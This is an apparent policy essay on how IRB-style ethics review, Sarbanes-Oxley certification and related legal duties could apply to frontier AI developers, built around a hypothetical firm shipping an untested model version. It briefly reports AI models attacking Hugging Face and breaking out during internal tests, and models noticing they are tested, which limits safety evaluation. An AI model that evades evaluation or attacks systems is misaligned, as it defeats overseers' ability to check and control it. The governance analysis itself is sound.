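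Since December 2023, US exchanges have also required listed companies that correct their accounts to recover excess bonuses from all their executive officers for the previous three years, even if no one did anything wrong. These rules cover only pay that depends on financial results or the share price. If Larkfield's head of research earned a $1 million bonus for launching L4 on time and the safety review turned out to be false, the company could leave its accounts unchanged and the head of research could keep the bonus.

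### The privacy reviews that Facebook had to do

The closest thing in US law to a binding internal safety review concerns privacy. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order not to mislead users about who could see their data. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had violated the order, and in July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about a month's revenue, and accept a new 20-year order. A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020.

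Under the new order, Facebook must review every new or modified product, service or practice for privacy before introducing it. If one presents a material risk, staff must write a privacy review statement that describes what data the product collects, what could go wrong and which safeguards the company will use. They must also list any other safeguards they knew about but did not adopt, and explain why they rejected each one. An investigator can later use the statement to see which other safeguards the company knew about.

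The order also requires an independent committee of directors to oversee privacy, and only a supermajority vote can remove its members. The committee approves the compliance officers who run the programme, and only the committee, not Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, can dismiss them. These protections against dismissal are much stronger than those Anthropic's published policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer or OpenAI's framework gives its Safety Advisory Group.

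Zuckerberg and the compliance officers each certify to the FTC every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and submit a broader certification every year. They can personally face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. The compliance officers also send a quarterly report on the reviews to Zuckerberg and to an outside assessor, whom the FTC can approve or remove. The assessor must gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what managers assert, and reports to the directors' committee every quarter.

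None of this lets the committee or the assessor stop a product. Rohit Chopra, one of two FTC commissioners who voted against the settlement, complained that it left Facebook's business model unchanged and let the company decide how much privacy its users would get. He also objected that it protected Facebook's executives from claims over past conduct. The first criticism is largely right. If Larkfield were under such an order, it could record a serious danger in L4, reject the best safeguard because it would delay the launch, write down that reason and release the model. It would have trouble explaining the decision later, and that prospect might be enough to change its mind.

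There is little public evidence on results, because outsiders can't read the review statements. Meta, formerly Facebook, says it has spent billions of dollars on its privacy programme. But in May 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses that put the public at substantial risk, and alleged that Meta had misled parents about a messaging app for children. It proposed to bar Meta from launching anything new until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied. This would have given the outside assessor the power to block launches as well as the duty to report. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and went to court to block it.

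NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and often get an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions. In September 2025 Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, alleged in a lawsuit that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data, in breach of the order, and that Meta had retaliated against him for saying so. Meta disputes his account. If Baig is right, Meta's signed certifications left out a basic failure for several years, but no court has found that he is.

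### Sullivan and SolarWinds

In November 2016 hackers told Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, that they had taken data on millions of its users and drivers. The FTC was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Sullivan had testified to the agency under oath ten days earlier. He arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme for researchers who report bugs, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The FTC learned of the breach a year later, after Uber had replaced its chief executive.

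In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. Prosecutors wanted 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. His crime was hiding the breach from an agency that was asking about that subject, and prosecutors did not have to show that he had been careless about security. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, knew about the payment, but prosecutors never charged him.

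The SEC failed when it tried to extend the rules on internal accounting controls to cybersecurity. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, whose software thousands of companies and government agencies used. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. Among other claims, it argued that poor security was a failure of the company's internal accounting controls. Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected that argument in July 2024, because accounting controls are meant to keep financial records accurate, and he dismissed most of the case. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

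SolarWinds had published a security statement for customers on its website that described strict password and access rules. The SEC alleged that staff knew the company wasn't following them. Engelmayer let this claim continue, finding that investors could also have relied on the statement, so the SEC could have tried to prove fraud if it had continued the case. A safety framework on an AI developer's website is a similar kind of document. But the accounting-controls ruling makes it unlikely that a bad review of L4 would count as a failure of financial controls.

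### What directors have to watch

Most large US companies, including Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business, are incorporated in Delaware, so their directors' duties come mainly from Delaware's judges. In 1996, in a case about illegal payments to doctors by the health-care company Caremark, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting to them on whether the company is obeying the law. He also thought that a claim that directors had failed in this duty was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

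The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in 2006 that a shareholder can succeed by showing either that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up any reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its reports. Carelessness isn't enough in either case, because the shareholder has to show bad faith.

Few had managed this when *Marchand v. Barnhill* reached the same court in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people had died. Managers had received several worrying test results, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Blue Bell pointed out that it had followed the food-safety regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. The court let the case proceed anyway, because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that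 made only ice cream. The parties settled for $60 million.

In the Boeing case, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety. Two 737 MAX airliners had crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Zurn found in 2021 that shareholders had plausibly alleged both kinds of failure. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and after the first crash it had treated the matter largely as a publicity problem. Boeing's insurers paid a $237.5 million settlement, and the company agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

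In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. McDonald's shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, for ignoring a culture of sexual harassment. An officer's duty normally covers only their own area and includes reporting serious warnings to the chief executive or the board. By that reasoning, a head of safety at an AI developer who hid a failed test could be liable to the company. But weeks later Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors. He then dismissed the claim against Fairhurst as well, because a board that faced no serious claim itself could decide whether to sue him.

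That outcome is typical. The shareholder sues on the company's behalf, so the board normally decides whether the case goes ahead. To proceed without the board's consent, the shareholder has to describe specific facts suggesting bad faith before obtaining any evidence through the lawsuit. Shareholders usually rely on board minutes, which they have a right to inspect for a proper purpose. In 2025, Delaware limited that right mostly to formal records. If the minutes show that the board met and discussed the danger, even badly, the claim will probably fail.

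SolarWinds's directors won on this basis in 2022. Their cybersecurity committee had not reported to the full board for more than two years, but it existed, and the judge saw no sign of bad faith. He also doubted that directors could breach this duty by managing a danger badly if the company had broken no law. SB 53 reduces that obstacle for shareholders of large AI developers, because a developer that ignores its own safety framework now breaks the law.

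Suppose L4 causes a disaster and a Larkfield shareholder obtains the board's minutes. If the board had never discussed safety reviews, the case would look like Blue Bell. If the minutes showed that a director asked why reviewers had used April's tests for the June model, and the board moved on to the next item, the case would look like one in which directors ignored a warning. But if a manager had given the board's safety committee a falsified file and the committee had believed it, the directors would almost certainly win. The people L4 had hurt couldn't bring this kind of claim, and any money recovered would go to Larkfield.

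### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, classes Anthropic as a non-accelerated filer, which doesn't need an auditor's opinion on its controls. Anthropic will soon be too large for that category. It also didn't tick the box for emerging growth companies, which can put off the auditor's opinion for up to five years. The table shows what follows if the SEC's rules stay as they are, and how OpenAI compares.

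| Duty | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No falsifying records to obstruct a federal agency | Already applied | Applies |
| Directors' and officers' duty of oversight | Already applied | Applies |
| Liability for material misstatements to investors | Applies, including to the listing documents | Applies to private share sales, under general fraud law |
| Recovery of excess bonuses after a correction of the accounts | Applies | Does not apply |
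| Fully independent audit committee | Within a year of listing | Does not apply |
| Certification by the chief executive and finance chief | From the first periodic report, probably the one for 2026, due by the end of March 2027 | Does not apply |
| Management's assessment of financial controls, with an auditor's opinion | Annual report for 2027, due in early 2028 | Does not apply |

Anthropic is exempt from some other Nasdaq rules because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of its board, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company." According to The Standard, the exemption allows Daniela Amodei to sit on the nominating committee, which would otherwise consist of independent directors. The exemption doesn't cover the audit committee.

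Nothing in the table requires Anthropic to review a model before releasing it, but the company describes such a process in its IPO filing. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), a team analyses what each new model could do for cyberattackers, the company decides case by case whether to release it, and the board's safety and risk committee helps with oversight. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on such decisions. Investors therefore learn that a process exists, but the law doesn't give the board the final say over it.

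The SEC doesn't judge it either. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains that the agency's staff may ask a company to substantiate claims in a draft. But the SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus, and it has no laboratory to test Claude.

### When a safety statement becomes a statement to investors

Financial certification covers model safety only indirectly. The section 906 certification, which carries criminal penalties, concerns the company's financial condition and results, while the section 302 certification covers any material falsehood in the report. Suppose Larkfield's annual report stated that outside biologists tested every model before release, and the chief executive knew that they hadn't tested L4. His section 302 certification would be false if the misstatement mattered to investors.

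The legal test is whether a reasonable investor would probably have considered the fact important. Anthropic would find it hard to argue that safety is never important to investors. It told them that if models developed too quickly for adequate safeguards, the result "could adversely affect our business", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also admitted new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate them. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft in which Anthropic said that models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety.

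These warnings partly protect the company, since investors can't easily complain about a danger they were told of. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic said it could not guarantee adequate safeguards and warned that someone might inadvertently disable its classifiers. But courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Anthropic had disclosed the lapse in its biological-weapons filters before the filing, so an investor would struggle to claim surprise. Larkfield would not have that defence if it warned in its annual report that filters might fail while concealing that they were off.

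Judges also tend to dismiss vague claims, such as "we take safety seriously", as promotional talk that no sensible investor relies on, while a precise promise is easier to prove false. Going public therefore gives Anthropic's lawyers a reason to prefer vague language in its safety documents, much as SB 53 gave developers a reason to promise less in the frameworks it requires.

### The cost of a delay

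Public investors also change what a refusal costs. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is inherent to staying at the frontier. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage, while many of its computing costs are fixed. National Law Review reports that its contractual obligations came to $895.4 billion by its amended filing of 2 November.

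Sharma, who works on international AI standards, suggests that before approving any launch, a company should calculate how a 90-day delay would affect its cash, its customers and its executives' pay. Anthropic could probably survive such a delay. Mowshowitz points out that it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it could keep selling its existing models. A delay would be harder if it made the company miss a forecast and its share price fell, because its employees own shares.

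As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated mission of developing AI responsibly. A director who votes to delay a model can cite that duty to defend the decision. Experts told Boston 25 News that the structure gives the company wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society, so a director can probably use the same defense for a vote to release quickly.

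Few people could challenge either decision. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed company must together own shares worth up to $2 million to sue over how its directors strike this balance. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can enforce the agreement governing Anthropic's trust only if they have held at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year and keep holding them throughout the case. At Anthropic's current value, that stake would be worth tens of billions of dollars.

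### OpenAI and the other developers

Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have filed certified reports for years, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in 2026. OpenAI remains private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but Sam Altman has signalled that it won't go ahead amid growing safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). While it stays private, OpenAI avoids pressure from public shareholders, and Altman doesn't have to certify quarterly reports. Ellen Aprill, a tax-law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

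OpenAI's directors still owe the duty of oversight. A shareholder who wanted to know whether the board had heard about the warnings before the Hugging Face attack could ask to inspect the board's minutes. A private company also cannot legally lie to its investors. Elizabeth Holmes's blood-testing company, Theranos, never listed its shares, but in 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding its investors about what its machines could do. She was sentenced to more than 11 years in prison.

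## Which of these mechanisms would carry over to AI developers?

The table sets AI developers beside the two older systems. The AI column describes the largest American developers in December 2026.

| Question | AI developers | Medical ethics review | Corporate controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can override a refusal? | Usually management. At OpenAI, the chief executive can overrule the safety advisers. | Nobody at the institution | Nobody can make an executive or auditor sign, but the company can replace them. |
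| What record does the law require? | A published safety framework, and a report with each new model | A protocol, minutes of the board's meetings and written reasons for a refusal | Signed certifications every quarter and a yearly assessment of controls |
| Who checks it? | Mostly the company, with evaluators it invites | Federal inspectors | An outside auditor, whose own work a federally supervised body inspects |
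| How often? | No fixed schedule in California | Boards review riskier studies yearly, but inspectors seldom visit the boards. | Every year |
| Who pays for a false one? | The company, up to $1 million per violation in California | The researcher, the institution and any product that relied on the data | The executive who signed, and the company |

### The wrong version of L4

Larkfield plans to release L4 on Friday. A trial showed that L4 can't help a novice make a pathogen, but on Monday one of the company's safety reviewers learns that the trial used the April version of the model, not the June version Larkfield is about to ship. The trial took five weeks, so nobody can repeat it by Friday. Larkfield doesn't know whether the June version is just as safe.

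No American law specifies whom the reviewer must tell. A California law requires Larkfield to give her an anonymous reporting channel and to pass reports to its directors at least once a quarter, but L4 could have been on sale for weeks by then. If Larkfield works like OpenAI, the chief executive can stop the release, and so can the board's safety committee if it hears in time. OpenAI's September guidelines reportedly call for an immediate plan to pause the affected training when a new problem might invalidate a safety case, but they don't cover releases. If a manager signs off anyway and Larkfield states in the system card that it tested the released version, the company could owe California up to $1 million, but the manager would owe nothing under that law.

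Now suppose L4 is an experimental drug at Westmere, and the toxicity tests used an earlier formulation. The lung specialist must promptly tell the ethics board, and she can't give volunteers the new formulation until the board approves the change. The board can suspend the study. The hospital's president can also stop it but can't restart it, and the FDA can halt it too. The specialist has signed a federal form promising to follow these rules. Knowingly making a false statement on the form is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and the FDA can bar her from future trials and disregard her data.

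In medicine, an ethics board decides whether a drug trial may start, while the FDA decides whether a company may sell the drug. A similar board would therefore be better suited to reviewing L4's internal tests and early use by staff than to reviewing its release.

In the corporate case, Larkfield has tested the controls in the April version of its accounting software but now runs the June version. A finance manager reports this gap to the finance chief. If the gap could let a serious error through, the finance chief and the chief executive must tell the auditor and the board's audit committee, and Larkfield must tell investors if it hasn't fixed the problem by the end of the year. The auditor can refuse to give a clean opinion but can't stop Larkfield from launching a product. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces a fine and prison, with a maximum sentence of 20 years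 if the certification is wilful.

Larkfield could combine the two mechanisms. The reviewer would report to a board that the chief executive can't overrule, and a named executive would sign a statement giving the fingerprint of the version the testers used. Anyone could then compare that fingerprint with that of the version on the release servers, without having to judge the biology.

### Money and the number of developers

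Duke produced a plan within four days of its suspension because it depended on federal grants. Frontier developers rely mainly on private revenue and investment, so no agency can threaten them in the same way. Brundage and colleagues suggest using government purchasing instead, by making audits a condition of selling AI to public bodies and setting especially strict conditions in health and defence. They also want public contracts to require explicit insurance against AI-related risks. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to ask which version Larkfield tested. A developer could still give up its government customers, so this threat is weaker than the one Duke faced.

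The small number of AI developers makes enforcement easier for a regulator. The US has too many ethics boards for federal inspectors to visit regularly, but a regulator could afford to keep a permanent inspector at each of a dozen AI companies. The small number is a disadvantage for private auditors, because an auditor that loses Anthropic or OpenAI as a client can't easily replace it.

### Telling an error from a lie

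Accountants have detailed rules for recording a sale, but AI developers have no comparable rules for deciding how many changes to a model make an old biology test worthless. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, argued that the field could take decades to become as rigorous as a mature industry. He wanted companies to publish rough commitments early and keep revising them, and suggested that critics look at how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the questions it has left open.

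Standards also differ between companies. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, points out that one developer might pause a model while another released a very similar one, because they had set different thresholds. An executive who certified that L4 was "acceptably safe" could be wrong in good faith, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove bad faith.

The certification should therefore cover facts that don't depend on mature science, such as who the testers were, which version they used, how long they had and whether anyone objected. Larkfield's manager couldn't plausibly defend a false statement that outside biologists came to the office as a difference of scientific opinion. The same file should record the judgement that L4 is safe enough and the reasons for it, but an honest mistake in that judgement shouldn't be a crime.

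Banking offers a way to narrow the differences between companies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks devised their own scenarios for testing their resilience. Ayobami notes that the Federal Reserve later supplied common scenarios, though banks could still use their own models to estimate losses. A regulator could likewise tell every developer which dangerous tasks to test its models on, and let each choose how to draw out the models' abilities.

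### Releases every few weeks

One hospital's ethics board took 122 days to review a single protocol. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. If a board had started reviewing GPT-6 Astra on its release date and taken as long, it would have decided in January 2027, after the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Developers partly choose how fast they release models. Mowshowitz thought the release cycle had become too fast and that users could skip a version without much loss. But even if developers released models half as often, several would already be on sale by the time of a yearly review.

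Corporate controls suit this problem better because an auditor tests the process that handles payments rather than checking every payment. Once a year, an auditor could try to load an unapproved model onto Larkfield's servers and see whether the system refused it. The system itself would check each release. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when a model changes. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as governance, with extra checks after a release or a serious incident and automated monitoring in between.

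### Secrets, shares and harm before release

Drug companies show ethics boards confidential protocols, and auditors read confidential accounts, so confidentiality alone is a poor reason for AI developers to refuse outside review. But confidentiality makes the reviewer's work harder for others to check, as with METR's redacted study of Anthropic's research.

Reviewers' shares are a more awkward problem. An ethics board excludes a member with a conflicting interest from a decision, and US rules bar auditors from owning shares in their clients. If an AI developer adopted either rule, many of its safety reviewers would have to stand aside because they own its shares. Suppose the Larkfield reviewer owns $2 million of the company's shares, and postponing L4 would lower their price by 5%. She would lose $100,000 if her objection led to a postponement. Larkfield could pay its reviewers in cash instead,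 but they might then earn less than the colleagues whose work they judge.

Anthropic's trust avoids this conflict. Its trustees vote through a single share that has no economic rights and that they can't sell, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. But the trust can't choose a majority of the board on its own. It directly elects three of the seven directors, and its nominee for a fourth seat needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control.

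Harm can also come before release, as it did when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal tests. Corporate law mostly acts after investors have lost money. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that liability rules assume a company can pay for the damage it causes, which isn't true of a catastrophe. Medicine's rule that approval comes before the first dose would fit better if it applied from the first internal test in which a model could do damage.

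Stix and colleagues proposed something similar in April 2025, 15 months before the Hugging Face attack. They drew on the rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides. Before staff could use a powerful new model, the developer would test whether it schemed against its developers, decide who needed access and write an internal system card for cleared employees and government agencies. The two oversight bodies they recommended would enforce these requirements. OpenAI's stage reviews and Control Room now do some of this work, but OpenAI's management runs both.

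### Trials of ethics boards

Stanford University has tried the medical model on AI research. Its Ethics and Society Review considers a project's long-range effects on society, which medical boards are supposed to disregard. Researchers could not receive money from one of the university's main AI grant programmes until they had described how their project might harm society and answered a panel's concerns.

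*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of a panel that reviewed 41 research proposals. The panel most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, the choice of people to consult, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. In surveys and interviews, 58% of the participating researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to use it again. These self-reports don't show that the finished research was safer. The panel also worked mainly by improving proposals, so the trial gives little evidence of what would happen if a panel refused a project worth billions of dollars.

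A company has no outside grant to lose, but it controls its own computing power. Larkfield could withhold computing time from a training run until the review was complete, much as Stanford withheld grant money. The head of research would then want the review finished as much as the reviewers did.

Companies' own ethics boards have a mixed record. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices a company has to make: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, its resources, and how it makes decisions and whether they are binding. Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, shows why the last choice matters. In 2022 it announced plans for a Taser-armed drone shortly after its ethics board had voted against a limited police trial of the idea. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days. The resignations worked, but the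 board lost nine people who could have objected to later products.

Meta's Oversight Board has stronger powers but covers a narrower subject. Meta has promised to carry out its rulings on individual posts and funds it through a separate trust. A developer could set up a similar body to rule on model releases, though delaying a model would cost far more than restoring a post.

Schuett has also argued, in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, that developers should have internal auditors who report to the board instead of to management. These auditors could also receive whistleblowers' reports. He acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise a bad practice. An auditor with no training in biology could spot the wrong version of L4, so the last limit matters less in that case.

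### The case against copying IRBs

The legal scholar Carl Schneider argued in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that IRBs do more harm than good, because they delay useful research and rarely prevent injuries. One of the best examples for critics of IRBs is a hospital checklist that sharply reduced bloodstream infections in Michigan. In 2007 federal regulators decided that the project had needed fuller ethics review, and the hospitals stopped collecting data until the regulators relented in early 2008. A review board at an AI developer could likewise delay a model that would help defenders find security flaws.

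A deadline would limit the delay from review. The FDA has 30 days to object to a new drug trial before the trial may begin. A board for AI could have the same 30 days, and could extend them if it named the missing test. Medical researchers may also act without approval to remove an immediate hazard, and Larkfield would need the same exception to patch a dangerous fault. These rules would reduce the delays that review causes, but some good models would still arrive later.

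Box-ticking is harder to prevent, since a board can keep perfect minutes while approving a dangerous drug. A developer could test its reviewers by occasionally giving them a faulty file, such as one with results from the wrong model version, and telling the directors how many of these files the reviewers caught. This would resemble the government's test with a fake implant, except that the reviewers would know to expect such tests.

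The best reply to the worry about capture is that AI developers' current arrangements are no better protected. OpenAI's leadership already appoints its safety advisers, and outside members with fixed terms would be harder to control. But few people can judge a frontier model's biological risks, and many of those who can have worked for developers or depend on developers for access. Medicine, by contrast, can draw on thousands of doctors who have never worked for the company running the trial.

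### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies want to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

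Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted the government involved. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-backed body in July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). That month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on one. The White House drafted an order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for a Chinese financial news site. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves.

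SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and specify how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments. The last task could be the most useful. A common rule on which model changes require a new biology test would settle most of the argument about L4 and make a later excuse harder to believe.

The companies have modelled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. But the SEC supervises FINRA, and most brokers who deal with the public have to join. FINRA can fine members or expel them, which ends their business with the public. SAFA has no such control over developers, and its enforcement powers remain undefined (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). If it expelled Larkfield for shipping the wrong version, Larkfield could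 still sell L4.

Members could agree by contract to pay penalties, and large customers could refuse to buy from non-members. But an agreement among competitors to hold back products may raise antitrust problems. Mowshowitz argues that these problems disappear if the companies are responding to a law or a lawsuit, which is another reason to involve the government.

The three companies also haven't settled who would have to take part or whether SAFA would test models itself. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to join the first round of assessments, and that some people in the industry fear SAFA could shut smaller competitors out of writing the standards. The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. The companies had not approached everyone on their list. Both Barnes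 and Christiano have the expertise, but Christiano would help set standards for a company he already oversees.

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but argues that they can't replace public oversight. The plan to accredit auditors supports his view, because the companies being audited would help decide who may audit them. Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit overseer, but the government would have to approve its standards, and the overseer could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

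### Auditors required by law

Some states are moving faster than the industry. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary of the emerging rules. California has passed one law on organisations that verify AI systems and another that creates a public register of AI auditors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations in November 2026 that go further. Under them, the state, rather than each company, would set minimum standards, developers would need independent testing during training as well as before release, and the state could order an emergency shutdown.

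Anthropic's draft federal bill would also require routine outside evaluation. The government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. That power would do little about L4, because the government would have to show that the risk was imminent, and without the missing test the risk is unknown. A rule against releasing an untested version would be much easier to apply.

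Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, wants to extend the Sarbanes-Oxley model to AI safety. In *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (The Korea Times, 2026), she proposes regular outside audits of critical safety controls and regulatory scrutiny of any material weakness. She points out that Anthropic traced its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests to miscommunication with a partner and badly configured test environments. Auditors of controls already look for organisational failures of this kind. The proposal would probably need a new law, since a judge has refused to treat cybersecurity as a matter of accounting controls.

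A stock exchange could act sooner. On 1 December 2026, the Long-Term Stock Exchange asked the SEC to approve standards requiring a yearly independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). But an exchange can set listing rules only for companies that list on it, and Anthropic chose Nasdaq.

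### What each mechanism needs

Larkfield could adopt several of these mechanisms this month and drop them just as quickly. A contract is effective only if the other party is willing to enforce it. The table lists the minimum each mechanism needs to work.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant records that identify the tested version | Company alone | Larkfield controls its own files and servers. |
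| Internal audit that reports to the board | Company alone | The directors can create it. |
| Cash pay for safety reviewers | Company alone | Existing staff may have to agree to new terms. |
| A refusal that management can't override | Contract | Larkfield can write the rule alone, but an outsider must be able to stop it from repealing the rule. |
| Bonuses that executives repay after a false review | Contract | Executives have to accept the term in their employment agreements. |
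| Outside audit | Contract | A law is necessary only to reach developers that refuse. |
| Loss of customers or insurance after a bad review | Contract | Buyers and insurers can set conditions, including public buyers. |
| Auditors whom the developer doesn't choose or pay | Contract | Developers could pay into a common fund, but a law would stop them from leaving it. |
| Prison or public fines for a false certification | Law | A company can dismiss an executive but can't prosecute one. |
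| An inspector of auditors with power to disqualify them | Law | Otherwise a developer could keep using a disqualified auditor. |
| Approval by a public body before release or risky internal use | Law | Only a government can bind a developer that never agreed. |
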